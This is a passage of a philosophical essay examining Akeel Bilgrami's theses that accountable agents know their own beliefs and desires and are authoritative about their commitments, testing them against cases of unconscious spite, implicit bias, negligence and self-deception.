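The argument has to be about justified resentment, because people often resent others for acts done unknowingly. Krista Lawlor, in her review of the book, points out that we find fault with a self-deceived person's spite. Bilgrami agrees but thinks we aren't justified in doing so. To defend this, he has to say when reactive attitudes are justified at all, a question Strawson refused to ask.

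A determinist might argue that, if everything has a cause, resentment is always out of place, and we should try to repair wrongdoers instead of blaming them. Normore recalls that Richard Rorty, inspired by Freud, similarly recommended replacing blame and punishment with therapy and adjustment. Strawson's main reply was that we couldn't live like that, or even seriously imagine it.

Bilgrami calls this reply complacent. Alienated people often can't be bothered to judge anybody, and we can imagine their indifference becoming complete. Someone could even kill herself to stop being an agent. If giving up the attitudes is possible, it is reasonable to ask why we should keep them.

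His own answer is that they serve particular things we value, such as friendship. Two people who never resented a betrayal or felt grateful for a kindness would hardly be friends, so anyone who values friendship has a reason to keep the attitudes that go with it. If someone then asks what is good about friendship, the answer will mention other values, and so on, without ever reaching one that needs no support. Bilgrami compares this to coherentism about belief, on which beliefs support one another without resting on a foundation. His answer won't persuade a determinist who has already stopped valuing anything, but he isn't trying to give reasons that would appeal to someone outside agency altogether.

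Baldwin objects that Strawson had already justified reactive attitudes by saying that they rest on a demand for goodwill that people make of one another. Bilgrami quotes Strawson in reply, and reads him as holding that all ordinary relationships involve these attitudes and that we can't give up either the attitudes or the relationships. That explains why we have the attitudes but doesn't justify them.

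Even if friendship justifies resentment in general, it doesn't obviously justify Bilgrami's premise that justified resentment requires self-knowledge. Suppose a man keeps belittling his friend without noticing that he enjoys it. Someone who values friendship might well think the man ought to have noticed. The premise therefore needs a defence of its own.

### Would a causal mechanism do as well?

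On what Bilgrami calls the causal-perceptual account, self-knowledge depends on a mechanism. For example, wanting a drink causes someone to believe that she wants one, and this belief is knowledge because the mechanism is reliable. Bilgrami objects that mechanisms sometimes fail, and that there is no reason why they should fail only when people aren't responsible for what they do. Whether a mechanism has failed is a separate question from whether resentment is justified. He argues that since accountability and self-knowledge always go together, the mechanism can't explain self-knowledge.

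Baldwin is not persuaded, because he thinks a sensible causal theorist would make the mechanism part of agency itself. Donald Davidson and many others hold that reasons cause actions, so acting for a reason already involves causation. The theorist can add that, in a rational agent, a desire also causes the agent's belief that she has it. On this account, responsible agency requires this connection, so transparency follows without further argument.

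Bilgrami replies that agency can involve any amount of causation, so long as causation isn't what explains self-knowledge. He thinks that accountable agents would know their own minds even if first-order states did not cause second-order beliefs. He also repeats that whether a mechanism fails does not depend on whether the agent was responsible.

On his own view, however, they do seem to be connected. Suppose the mechanism fails in Tom, and he acts on an urge to humiliate a colleague without knowing he has it. According to Bilgrami, nobody would be justified in resenting this, because Tom didn't know of the urge. So if Bilgrami is right about blame, any failure that left Tom ignorant of his urge would also leave him unaccountable for acting on it.

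Voting works in a similar way. Suppose that only registered people may vote and that they have to register by post. If the post loses somebody's form, that person can't vote, so there are still no unregistered voters. All voters are registered because the rule excludes everyone else, though each of them became registered by posting a form that arrived.

Bilgrami anticipates part of this objection. He says we can't treat reactive attitudes as simply responding to the causal facts, because on Strawson's view we can't tell which causes matter without considering those attitudes. This is plausible for coercion, since it is hard to say how tempting a bribe has to be before it coerces. It is much less plausible when the question is whether Tom knew of his urge. If we had to decide whether to resent him before we could say what he knew, his ignorance couldn't be our reason for not resenting him,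 and Bilgrami's argument requires that it be.

So Baldwin seems to be right that the accountability argument is compatible with a causal mechanism. Bilgrami can still say that the ethics of blame explains why accountable people always know the desires they act on. But the argument doesn't establish his further claim that self-knowledge "comes for free", meaning that to have a desire in the course of an accountable life is already to know it, without perceiving, inferring or checking anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main burden on agentialists is to explain how agency provides knowledge, since most knowledge depends on the thing known. For example, someone knows where her dog is only if her belief depends on where the dog is. A causal mechanism would make a belief about a desire depend on the desire in the same way.

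Bilgrami's remarks on psychoanalysis support the same conclusion. He thinks that others may justifiably resent a patient who discovers a repressed desire and then acts on it. According to Tekin, an appendix to the book discusses this kind of self-knowledge, which people gain by inquiry and inference. If knowledge gained by inquiry is enough to make someone accountable, then her being accountable doesn't show that she knew her desire without inquiry. A man who infers that he is jealous from how he behaves at parties can be accountable for his jealousy from then on.

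### Aspects of thought that nobody needs to know

Jackman grants the argument from accountability and asks how much self-knowledge it would show we have. His main case involves externalism, the view that what someone is thinking depends partly on her surroundings. Philosophers imagine a substance, XYZ, that seems just like water but has a different chemical structure. Suppose a man who knows no chemistry plans to drown a puppy in a tub of what he calls water. Whether he is thinking of H2O or XYZ depends on which is in his environment, and he can't tell them apart. But his plan is equally bad either way. Accountability requires him to know only what is relevant to blame, so the argument gives no reason to suppose that he knows which substance he is thinking of.

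Jackman compares beliefs with actions. Someone comes home and turns on the light, unaware that a stranger has wired the switch to a bomb. The explosion kills a roomful of people. She set off the bomb, but she is not to blame, because she didn't know she was doing it. Jackman argues that if people can do things under descriptions they don't know, they can also believe things under descriptions they don't know.

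In an earlier book, *Belief and Meaning* (1992), Bilgrami tried to rule this out. He required that we describe people's thoughts in terms they would recognise, so that Locke could have believed that there was water in his bathtub but not that there was H2O in it. His reason was that people are rationally responsible for their beliefs. Jackman replies that this reason supports the requirement only when we are judging how rational somebody is. For other purposes, we may want a description that the thinker would not accept. It is useful to know that Oedipus intends to marry his mother, even though he would never put it that way.

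Jackman thinks these gaps in self-knowledge are tolerable, and the words "to the extent that" in the full version of the thesis already allow for them. The gaps matter more with dispositions than with water, because there is so much to know about a disposition. A woman may know that she likes to win arguments but not that she cares most about beating her younger brother, or that the liking began at school. Nobody is likely to blame her for where it began, so the thesis gives no reason to think she knows that. But her brother may well mind being her favourite target, and if he does, she is accountable for that aspect of the disposition only if she knows about it.

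### Is the thesis trivial?

After so many qualifications, the thesis may seem to have no content left. Bar-On observes that one can deal with apparent counterexamples by saying that, to the extent that a belief is mine, I can be said to believe that I have it. If Kate doesn't know that she trusts her mother, then her trust must fall outside her accountable agency. If a repressed belief makes a man miss his own wedding, then on Bilgrami's view he is not to blame for missing it. It seems that Bilgrami could dismiss any counterexample in this way.

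To call someone "accountable" here is to say that reactive attitudes towards her are justified, and people can disagree about that even when they agree about what she knew. The thesis is therefore not trivial, as it would be if "accountable" meant "self-aware". The full version amounts to the claim that nobody can be justified in resenting someone for a desire she doesn't know she has, or for what she does because of it. Many people would reject this, including those who think that negligence or unconscious spite deserves blame. The law sometimes imposes strict liability, holding people liable whatever they knew. Bilgrami accepts that his view seems to leave no room for a moral counterpart to this, and that this may be controversial.

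The claim is perhaps even more controversial when applied to gratitude, which is also a reactive attitude. Suppose Kate asks her mother to look after the baby for a week and tells herself that nobody else was free. Her mother sees that Kate trusts her and is grateful for it. It seems hard to believe that this gratitude is unjustified, as the thesis implies, because Kate doesn't know that she trusts her mother.

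Nearly all of the thesis's substance therefore comes from the premise that justified reactive attitudes require self-knowledge. This means psychological findings have limited bearing on whether the thesis is true. If psychologists found that people were unaware of nine tenths of their desires, Bilgrami could keep the thesis and conclude that we should resent one another much less than we do. Evidence that people knew themselves extremely well wouldn't support the thesis, because they might still be accountable for the few desires they had missed.

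The thesis is also not much help to someone who wonders whether she is jealous of her sister. According to the thesis, she knows of any jealousy for which others could justifiably resent her. But on Bilgrami's view, they could justifiably resent her for it only if she already knew of it, and that is what she is unsure about.

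## Whether people are accountable for dispositions they do not know

The accountability argument depends on the premise that nobody can justifiably resent an agent for acting on a disposition she doesn't know she has. In her 2008 review for the journal *Mind*, Lawlor objects that when a self-deceived person harms somebody out of spite, we fault her for her spitefulness and not only for her ignorance of the harm.

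Suppose Joan tells a dinner party about her sister's five failed driving tests. She does it out of spite, but she sincerely thinks she is being funny, and she doesn't notice that her sister is hurt. Most people would think her worse than a guest who told the same story out of affection and was equally unobservant. So they blame Joan for her spite, not only for failing to notice the hurt.

Bilgrami denies only that resenting unconscious spite is justified, so more examples of people resenting it won't refute him. His opponents have to show that the spiteful person deserves the resentment.

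At the dinner party, Joan does not know what she is doing to her sister or why, and on Bilgrami's view either kind of ignorance would excuse her. To test whether ignorance of her motive alone is enough to excuse her, suppose instead that she sees her sister wince and carries on, telling herself that a bit of teasing will toughen her sister up. Now she knows that she is hurting her sister, but not that she is doing it out of spite.

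### Strict liability and negligence

Bilgrami concedes that his view leaves no room for a moral counterpart to strict liability, but this may not weaken his view much. Under strict liability, a company may have to compensate a customer whose kettle exploded even if the company took every precaution. There are practical reasons for this rule, such as encouraging companies to make safer kettles, and they don't depend on anyone deserving resentment.

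Criminal punishment is a better comparison, since it expresses condemnation. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) describes how worries about punishing people who were not at fault led to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. The article takes the unusual view that a person can deserve blame and punishment for a crime she had no part in, because of her relationship to the criminal. If that is right, blame doesn't always require the agent to have done anything, let alone to have known why she did it.

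But even those who think that punishment requires fault needn't accept Bilgrami's premise. Baldwin connects it with the legal requirement of *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which he takes to imply that the agent understood his intentions and beliefs in acting as he did. Courts usually ask what a defendant intended and what he knew about his act, and care much less about his deeper motives. If a man poisons his business partner out of envy but thinks he is doing it for the money, pleading that he was unaware of the envy will do little for his defence.

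Negligence is harder for Bilgrami, because we blame negligent people for harm they didn't know they were doing. *Involuntary Sins* (Adams 1985) discusses the philosopher Alan Donagan's view that ignorance is culpable only if it results from a lack of due care, which Donagan understood as a voluntary omission. For example, a driver who reverses without looking doesn't know there is a child behind the car, but she does know she isn't looking. Bilgrami could accept blaming her for that omission, since she knows about it. To blame Joan for her spite in the same way, we would have to find an earlier occasion when she knowingly failed to examine her motives.

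### Faults that people have not noticed

Adams argues that a disposition like this may not trace back to any earlier wrongdoing. He asks the reader to imagine realising that she is ungrateful to someone who made great sacrifices for her, and even resents this person because she hates being in anyone's debt. She may have treated her benefactor coldly, but she did so because she was already ungrateful. She also failed to fight her ingratitude, but she didn't know about it, and nobody blames a householder for ignoring termites he had no reason to suspect.

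Adams thinks that the ungrateful woman should have known about her ingratitude, but not about the termites. She probably didn't know she was ungrateful because she cared more about thinking well of herself than about the truth, but she didn't choose that priority either. When we look for a voluntary fault behind her ignorance, we keep finding attitudes that nobody chose, so Adams concludes that we are directly responsible for such attitudes.

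On his view, never having noticed one's jealousy or ingratitude does not excuse it. Knowing about it affects blame mainly through how the person responds. Someone who knows that she is jealous is usually worse than someone who has no idea if she does nothing about it, and usually better if she struggles against it.

Self-righteousness makes the point especially clear, because it partly consists in being blind to one's own faults, including self-righteousness itself. If ignorance were an excuse, the most self-righteous people would escape blame, while those who had begun to suspect they were self-righteous would not. I think this is the most difficult case for Bilgrami's premise.

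Adams holds people responsible for only some of their states. He tentatively suggests that we are responsible for a state of mind directed at something if that state is a response to information rich enough for a fairly adequate ethical appreciation of the thing. The ungrateful woman meets this condition because she knows what her benefactor did for her. The condition does not require her to know anything about her own mind. Hunger and many of young children's states do not meet it.

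Adams leaves open whether people are to blame for a general irritability that isn't directed at anything in particular. He would blame a man for being unjustly angry with a plumber, but might not blame him for having a short temper. The same doubt applies to any disposition that is not an attitude towards someone or something.

Bilgrami can still say that all this describes how we blame people and doesn't justify it. But Adams also says what blame is good for. People who accept responsibility for their bad attitudes are more likely to change them. They are also more likely to reconcile with those they have wronged, because someone who won't admit her own part in a quarrel will think the other person more responsible for it than he is. Bilgrami himself justifies resentment by its contribution to things like friendship, so he should take these reasons seriously.

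Bilgrami might reply that the benefits begin only once a person has accepted the criticism, by which time she knows about her attitude. But people often discover their attitudes because somebody reproaches them. One of Adams's examples of a reproach is "You don't really feel sorry for what you've done!" If Bilgrami is right, the first friend who says this with resentment may be unjustified, while another who says it an hour later, once she has accepted it, may be justified. He could advise the first friend to pass on the information calmly and save any resentment for later, which is a possible model of friendship but an odd one.

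His view also seems to have an odd consequence for remorse. When Joan recognises her spite, she may feel guilty about the dinner party, although on his view nobody was justified in resenting what she did out of spite that evening. But this may not be a contradiction. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, notes Bernard Williams's argument that people can rationally hold some reactive attitudes towards themselves even for things they were not responsible for. If so, Joan's guilt and her sister's resentment may be justified under quite different conditions.

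### Being answerable for an attitude

Angela Smith also thinks that people are responsible for attitudes they neither chose nor noticed, but she explains this by the attitudes' connection with reasons. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) restates the view she defended in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005). On this view, a person is responsible for something if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgements, her judgements about what matters and what counts as a reason. It then makes sense to ask her to justify it. A doctor might explain why someone is short, but it makes no sense to ask that person to justify her height, so she is not responsible for it.

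On this view, people are responsible for most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, and for many things they fail to notice or do. If a man forgets that his friend is having an operation, his forgetting may show how little he cares about it. He need not have thought consciously about his reasons to be responsible. But he is not automatically at fault, because being answerable for an attitude opens him to criticism only if the attitude violates a moral norm.

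Joan would be answerable for her spite because, in feeling it, she treats her sister's humiliation as worth bringing about. She would probably be baffled if anyone asked her to defend that judgement. David Shoemaker seems to think that asking a person to defend a judgement makes sense only if she is aware of it and endorses it. Smith replies that people often treat something as a reason without being fully aware that they do.

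It makes sense to ask someone to defend a view he doesn't realise he holds, but it may still be unfair to resent him before he has had a chance to consider it. Smith, in *On Being Responsible and Holding Responsible*, objects to accounts that define responsibility by when it would be fair to blame someone, on the grounds that they start from the person judging rather than the person judged. Bilgrami's account is open to this objection because he ties accountability to justified resentment.

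Suppose Joan has another sister who is just as spiteful. This sister may be in no position to resent Joan, but that doesn't make Joan any less responsible. Adams similarly says that a reproach can be deserved and still be wrong to make, perhaps because the matter is none of our business or because the offender is already trying hard to change. We can avoid this problem by taking "justified" in Bilgrami's premise to mean "deserved". The question is then whether someone can deserve resentment for a state she doesn't know she has.

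### Attributability and accountability

Perhaps both sides are right about different things. Levy discusses Gary Watson's distinction between two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. A trait is attributable to a person if it shows what she is like, so that we may call her cowardly or generous because of it. She is accountable for it if others may also hold it against her, for example by resenting her.

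This suggests a compromise. Joan's spite is attributable to her even before she knows about it, and her sister may rightly think less of her for it. But Joan is not accountable for the spite until she knows about it. Bilgrami could then accept nearly everything Lawlor says, since one can find fault with somebody without resenting her.

Lawrence Blum similarly thinks that we may morally criticise people for racist feelings but may not blame them, because such feelings aren't voluntary. Adams finds it strange to believe that a man's motives are thoroughly selfish and yet not blame him for them. He agrees that the state should punish only voluntary conduct, but he thinks that reproach is also a form of blame, and that people can deserve it for attitudes they never chose.

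Smith also rejects the distinction. Shoemaker argued that some attitudes are attributable to people who can't answer for them. In one of his examples, a mother can't stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care shows who she is, but that it would be pointless to ask for her reasons. Smith suspects, though she admits she can't prove it, that the mother does have reasons, which come from the life she shared with her son. A woman who gave up her son at birth would presumably not feel the same.

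She has a better argument about obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains many of a person's motives without making the person responsible for them. Someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital will take back the word after learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. When we call someone a coward, we seem to already assume that he can answer for what he did.

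Smith also denies that accountability is a further kind of responsibility. Shoemaker imagines a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them, and she is merely disappointed. In another version, he has affairs and she attacks him with a golf club. Smith points out that Martha might also lose patience over the carnations and complain with real resentment. George would have done nothing different, so her resentment can't show that he has a different kind of responsibility. She reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are much worse.

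I think the compromise is consistent, but it doesn't reconcile the two sides. They already agreed that unconscious spite reflects badly on Joan. Adams and Smith think it can also make her a fitting object of reproach or resentment, and anyone who accepts the compromise must deny this. The compromise does make Bilgrami's view easier to accept, because he doesn't have to say that nothing is wrong with Joan.

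### Implicit bias

An implicit bias is a tendency to treat members of some group differently, often against one's sincere beliefs and without realising it. Smith describes a person who consciously holds egalitarian views but finds herself treating someone's race as a reason not to trust or hire him. Smith thinks we can still ask her to justify this reaction, since her avowed beliefs don't determine what she treats as a reason.

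On Smith's view, whether people are answerable for a reaction depends on whether it contains an evaluative judgement. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people often make up their justifications afterwards. Smith replies that a quick intuition might itself contain an unconscious judgement, but she conceded in 2012 that no convincing experiment had settled the matter. Some biases may work like a product's position on a table, which influences shoppers without seeming to them to be a reason for choosing it. If so, Smith's view implies that people are not answerable for those biases.

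Adams seems to be stricter. His list of blameworthy failures includes perceiving members of a social group as less capable than they are, even if this doesn't result from any judgement about reasons. An employer with an excellent application in front of him has plenty of information about the applicant's abilities, so he probably meets Adams's condition.

It also matters how much the employer knows. Suppose Colin has never heard of implicit bias and has no reason to suspect himself. He then learns on a training course that people who believe in equality may still favour applicants with familiar names. A year later, a colleague shows him that he gives the same application a lower mark when it comes with a foreign name.

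Adams would presumably blame Colin for his bias from the beginning. Bilgrami would allow resentment of the bias only after the colleague's demonstration, because Colin learned about people in general on the course, but not yet about himself. In a passage that Jackman quotes, Bilgrami says that reactive attitudes are justified only to the extent that self-knowledge is present, so some resentment might be in order if Colin came home from the course half suspecting himself.

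Even if Colin suspected nothing, his colleagues could resent him for doing nothing after the course. He could have asked someone to remove the names from the applications, and he knew he hadn't. This is negligence in Donagan's sense, and Bilgrami can allow it. But it makes Colin blameworthy for his carelessness, not his bias, and Lawlor's objection was that we blame people for more than their ignorance.

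We can test whether carelessness is all we blame by comparing Colin with Martin, who went on the same course and also did nothing, but happens to be unbiased. If only carelessness counts, they deserve equal blame. Most people would probably think worse of Colin, but they would also think worse of a careless driver who hits a child than of one who gets home safely, and many philosophers put that down to luck. So the comparison doesn't show that Colin deserves blame for the bias itself. Experiments on how often people are aware of their biases can't show this either, although they help us tell how many people are in Colin's position.

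### Knowing the disposition, knowing the act and being able to find out

Three conditions are easy to confuse in these cases. We might think Joan deserves resentment only if she knows she is spiteful, only if she knows she is hurting her sister, or only if she could have found out about her spite. How we see the transparency thesis depends heavily on which of these conditions we accept.

If Joan has to know that she is spiteful to be accountable for her spite, the thesis stands as Bilgrami states it. Colin then can't be accountable for his bias until his colleague points it out, and the thoroughly self-righteous man is never accountable for his self-righteousness.

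If accountability only requires Joan to know what she is doing, the thesis fails for dispositions like hers. In the version where she sees her sister wince, Joan seems to know what she is doing without knowing about the spite behind it. Bilgrami might say that her sister resents *spiteful* teasing, and that Joan doesn't know her teasing is spiteful. Adams agrees that a man who doesn't realise his remark is contemptuous is not voluntarily contemptuous, but he still blames the man, chiefly for the attitude behind the remark. So describing the teasing as spiteful helps Bilgrami only if people are already excused for attitudes they don't notice.

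Suppose instead that Joan is accountable for a disposition as long as she can find out that she has it. This fits the common complaint that somebody "should have known", and it explains why termites are an excuse when ingratitude isn't. The transparency thesis would then become the weaker claim that, given agency, whoever has a belief or desire can find out that she has it. But Joan might find out by asking her sister or by noticing how often she jokes about driving tests. Her knowledge would then be much like anyone else's knowledge of her, and she would have to investigate to get it, which Bilgrami thinks self-knowledge does not require.

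We would also have to say how much searching can be expected of her. The woman who needed two years of psychoanalysis to discover her grudge may have had no reason to suspect it, and it would be harsh to resent her for it before then just because she could have paid for the analysis. So the condition should probably be that she could reasonably have been expected to find out. I find this more plausible than Bilgrami's premise, although it may still excuse the self-righteous man, because his fault makes it so hard for him to see what is wrong with him.

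Adams would still blame him, because Adams doesn't think blame for an attitude requires knowing about it or being able to find out. If Adams is right, people are accountable for some states they don't know they have, and the transparency thesis is false.

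## The authority thesis and why it stops at commitments

The authority thesis is the converse of the transparency thesis. It holds that anyone who believes that she believes or desires something does believe or desire it. Bilgrami defends this only for commitments, but for those he allows no exceptions. He admits that many philosophers find the claim very implausible because self-deception is so common, and self-deceived people seem to be exactly those who have false beliefs about what they think and want.

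Jackman calls the thesis far from uncontroversial and quotes a passage in which Bilgrami states it more weakly, as a presumption. Jackman also points out that the thesis covers only people's beliefs about what they *do* think, so someone who wrongly believes that she doesn't think something is not a counterexample.

### The woman who says her health is fine

Bilgrami's main example is a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine. Any friend can tell from her behaviour that she is very anxious about it, though she doesn't notice this herself. Perhaps she takes her pulse on the stairs and leaves the room when a hospital drama comes on.

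Bilgrami thinks she really does believe that her health is fine, but also has a conflicting belief that she is sick, or might be. He thinks she is unaware of this second belief, perhaps because the thought upsets her or because she is too busy to be ill. So he rejects the simpler diagnosis that she is wrong about the belief she reports.

So the hidden belief isn't transparent to her. Bilgrami accepts this because the transparency thesis covers only states within a person's accountable agency, and he thinks we can grant that this belief falls outside it.

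The woman still has a false belief about her own mind. If somebody asked whether she thinks she is ill, she would presumably say no, and on Bilgrami's diagnosis she would be wrong. Jackman's point explains why this doesn't refute the authority thesis, but also makes the thesis less reassuring than it sounds.

Another worry is that Bilgrami has made the woman irrational to save his thesis. Philosophers who write about interpretation often accept a principle of charity, which forbids attributing blatantly inconsistent beliefs to anyone. Bilgrami answers that an inconsistency is blatant only when nothing explains it, and the woman is inconsistent because she is unaware of one of her beliefs. In other cases people know about both beliefs but have never considered them together. For example, a financial adviser might tell clients that nobody can beat the market but still pick shares himself.

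This reply shows that Bilgrami's diagnosis is permissible, but not that it is better than the simple one. It also leaves open what kind of belief the hidden one is. On his view people know all their commitments, so the hidden belief must be a disposition, and then the charge of inconsistency is much weaker. The woman is committed to the belief that her health is fine but tends to behave as if it weren't, much as a man can be committed to patience and have a short temper. In *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, Coliva describes self-deception this way, as a conflict between a commissive attitude, which the person reports correctly, and a purely dispositional one, which makes her act against it.

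But Bilgrami needs a positive reason to think that the woman has the commitment, and her behaviour doesn't provide one. She could have it despite her behaviour, since people can fail to live up to their commitments.

### The sincerity argument

He finds one in what it takes to avow a belief sincerely. Imagine that the woman says, "I believe my health is fine." Her words are not themselves her second-order belief, but they express it if she is sincere. Bilgrami's argument then goes roughly as follows:

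1. Sincere avowals and second-order beliefs stand or fall together. If the woman is insincere, she has no second-order belief for anyone to call true or false.
2. Her anxious behaviour casts doubt on her sincerity. What would remove the doubt is her readiness, if she noticed how she was behaving, to accept criticism for it and try to do better.
3. That same readiness is enough for her to have the commitment she avows.
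4. So if her avowal is sincere, she has the commitment, and her second-order belief is true.

In support of step 2, Bilgrami asks what else could establish that she is sincere, but other things do seem able to. Victor, for example, tells his friends that he is committed to doing his share of the housework. He writes the same in a diary that nobody else reads, and he has no reason to lie. He expects that he would be mortified to learn he had been shirking. Then his partner shows him a tally for the past month, and he shrugs. The shrug surprises him, and he concludes that he never cared about it as much as he thought. Victor seems to have been sincere, because he said what he believed about himself, but wrong, because he lacked the readiness.

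Bilgrami could reply that Victor had no second-order belief and was only repeating a phrase. This must sometimes happen. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing Your Own Beliefs*, says that people can have trouble knowing even their own explicit judgements when they are attracted to half-empty phrases or aren't entirely persuaded by what they are saying. But an empty phrase would not explain why Victor was surprised when something he had expected of himself didn't happen.

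A better reply is that Victor was wrong only about a disposition, his tendency to feel mortified, and that the authority thesis doesn't cover dispositions. But Bilgrami explains commitments in terms of this kind of readiness. If Victor believed that he was ready to hold himself to doing the housework, it is hard to see what more he would have to believe to think he was committed to it.

The argument also moves from what *establishes* sincerity to what sincerity is. A fever may be the only sign that a baby has an infection, but a baby can have an infection without a fever. Similarly, even if a person's readiness were the only evidence of her sincerity, she might be sincere without it. So the argument doesn't prove the stronger claim Bilgrami needs, which Baldwin quotes from the book, that the conditions for a second-order belief are "the very same" as those for the state it is about.

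The stronger claim faces a different objection. If Victor's shrug shows that he never had the second-order belief, then nothing could count as being wrong about one's commitments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to claims of infallibility, often attributed to Wittgenstein, is that one can be right only where one could also be wrong. Crispin Wright says that someone is genuinely applying a concept only if error is possible. Bilgrami might not mind, since Bar-On quotes him as saying that self-knowledge is not an epistemological notion in the standard sense.

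Victor's case is less of a problem for the weaker version that Jackman quotes. Most people who sincerely say they believe something are ready to stand by it, so it is reasonable to presume that a sincere speaker has the commitment until she shows otherwise by shrugging.

### Kate and her therapist

Kate's therapist told her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it. Her belief is false, but nobody would call her insincere, so she looks like an obvious counterexample to the authority thesis. Whether she refutes it depends on what she thinks she is admitting.

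Suppose Kate leaves her baby with her mother for a week, and the therapist remarks that this is odd for someone who distrusts her mother. Kate might agree that she shouldn't have done it and resolve to hire a nanny next time. By Bilgrami's test, she is then committed to distrusting her mother. The therapist's diagnosis was wrong when he made it, but because Kate believed him, it is now true of her commitments. It is still false of her dispositions, since she tends to rely on her mother as before and no longer realizes it.

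She might instead say cheerfully that her mother is wonderful with the baby, and that the distrust must come out in other ways. She then thinks of her distrust as a condition that somebody else has detected, like high blood pressure. She doesn't think she ought to distrust her mother. Her belief is about a disposition, and Bilgrami can accept that it is false because he claims no authority for such beliefs.

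The case is harder for Bilgrami if the therapist tells Kate that she decided years ago, for good reasons, that her mother was unreliable, and has held herself to this judgement ever since. Suppose Kate believes this too, though she made no such decision and sees nothing wrong with trusting her mother. She then has a false belief about a commitment. Bilgrami would have to say that she doesn't really believe it, but people can believe almost anything about themselves if they hear it from someone they trust.

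He could avoid the problem by restricting the thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some claims of infallibility apply only to beliefs a person forms by a method nobody else could use, which would exclude Kate's.

Coliva similarly restricts the thesis in her replies to comments on *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*. Noticing that her son is behaving strangely, she might conclude, "I intend to take him for lunch, just the two of us", and form the intention in saying so. If she later recalls this intention and reasons that she needs to find a quiet restaurant, she is reporting it, presumably from memory, and her version of the thesis covers only the earlier step. Kate is also reporting, from testimony. The restriction deals with Kate's case, but it also means that, contrary to Bilgrami's claim, a second-order belief about a commitment is not always true simply because of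 what it is.

### Juliet's sincere belief in equality

The opposite problem arises when a person has excellent reasons for what she avows but doesn't act accordingly. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She finds the case for racial equality compelling and defends it sincerely and vehemently. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when another student does, and the bias affects her grading. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is intelligent than to believe that a white applicant is.

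Juliet may know all this and want to change. She sometimes tries to interpret black students' comments especially generously, though she can end up condescending to them.

She easily passes Bilgrami's test for commitment, since she accepts criticism of her bias and tries to overcome it. He would say she is right when she says, "I believe that the races are equally intelligent." She need not be deceiving herself, because she has a commitment and a contrary disposition and knows about both.

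Schwitzgebel treats Juliet, as he would Jane, as someone in between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. If someone asks which side Juliet will take in a debate, it is fine to say that she believes in equality, but if one black student is advising another about whether to take Juliet's class, it is fair to say that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. If he is right, what Juliet says about herself is not quite true, even though she is sincere and hides nothing from herself.

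Schwitzgebel also sets out four rival verdicts on cases of this kind (while noting that none of the philosophers he names discusses exactly Juliet's case). They have different implications for authority:

- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think that belief goes with a person's thoughtful responses. On their view Juliet believes in equality, so her avowal is true.
- Brie Gertler would attribute contradictory beliefs to her. The avowal is again true, though it leaves something out.
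- Darrell Rowbottom thinks that people shift between the two beliefs. Juliet would be right about herself during the debate and wrong while marking essays, if she still thought of herself as an egalitarian then.
- David Hunter would say that she believes the opposite of what she avows. This is the only one of the four views on which the avowal is simply false.

Zimmerman supports his view by appealing to our reactions to people. If someone absent-mindedly goes to throw rubbish where the bin used to be, we don't treat him as ignorant or try to argue him out of a mistake. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to cases like Juliet's are mixed. We can praise her for assessing the evidence well, but not for deep-set egalitarian convictions, and we can criticise her biased assumptions.

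Bilgrami can explain our mixed reaction to Juliet by saying that we praise her commitment and criticise her disposition. But this preserves her authority only if she uses "believe" to refer to the commitment. If she means to describe how she generally thinks and reacts, she is at best half right. On either reading, a black student would learn little from the avowal about how Juliet will mark her essay.

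### Why sincerity is not enough for a disposition

If Juliet said, "I tend to treat my students alike", she would be talking about a disposition. She might be sincere, and ready to accept criticism and do better if someone showed her that she was wrong, but this would not make her treat her students alike. To find out whether she has the tendency, we would have to look at her marking.

The sincerity argument therefore fails at step 3. Juliet's readiness may show that she means what she says and is committed to fairness, but it doesn't give her a tendency to be fair. A commitment also differs from a belief about her tendencies in how she should respond to failure. If she finds that she hasn't treated students alike, she should change how she marks if she is committed to treating them alike, but change her mind about herself if she only believed that she tended to.

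Schwitzgebel's view of belief leaves some room for authority even about dispositions. In *Knowing Your Own Beliefs*, he counts the tendency to say "I believe that P" among the many dispositions that make up believing that P, so anyone with this tendency already has a small part of the belief. He expects the tendency to match the others when the belief is normatively neutral, has a straightforward connection to behaviour, and shows itself mostly in explicit assertions or judgements. The belief that the library closes at six fits this description well, but Juliet's belief in equality fits it badly, because it is far from neutral and ought to show itself in many small reactions that she never puts into words.

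Tempers and biases get even less help from self-ascription. Saying "I'm biased" is no part of being biased.

It follows that someone can know a disposition for which she is accountable and still have no authority about dispositions. Suppose Nina gives in to an urge to read her daughter's diary. If her daughter is justified in resenting this, then on Bilgrami's view Nina knows about the urge. But it doesn't follow that Nina has every urge she thinks she has. She could know about every disposition for which anyone could justly resent her and still have many false beliefs about other dispositions.

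This makes transparency without authority fairly easy to achieve. A penitent who accused himself of every vice would have a true belief about each vice he had. Bilgrami, as Tekin pointed out, keeps only true belief from the ordinary notion of knowledge, so he seems to have to say that the penitent knows all his vices. Most people would say that he knows none of them, because he would have accused himself whether or not he had them. To exclude him, we would have to require the kind of dependence between vice and belief that a causal mechanism provides.

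Someone with dispositions but no commitments would have no authority at all. Bar-On describes Bilgrami's example of Oblomov, a chronically inactive man based on the hero of Goncharov's novel. States resembling beliefs and desires merely "assail" him, and because he never acts on any of them as an agent, Bilgrami denies that they are genuine beliefs and desires.

### Whether avowing a state creates it

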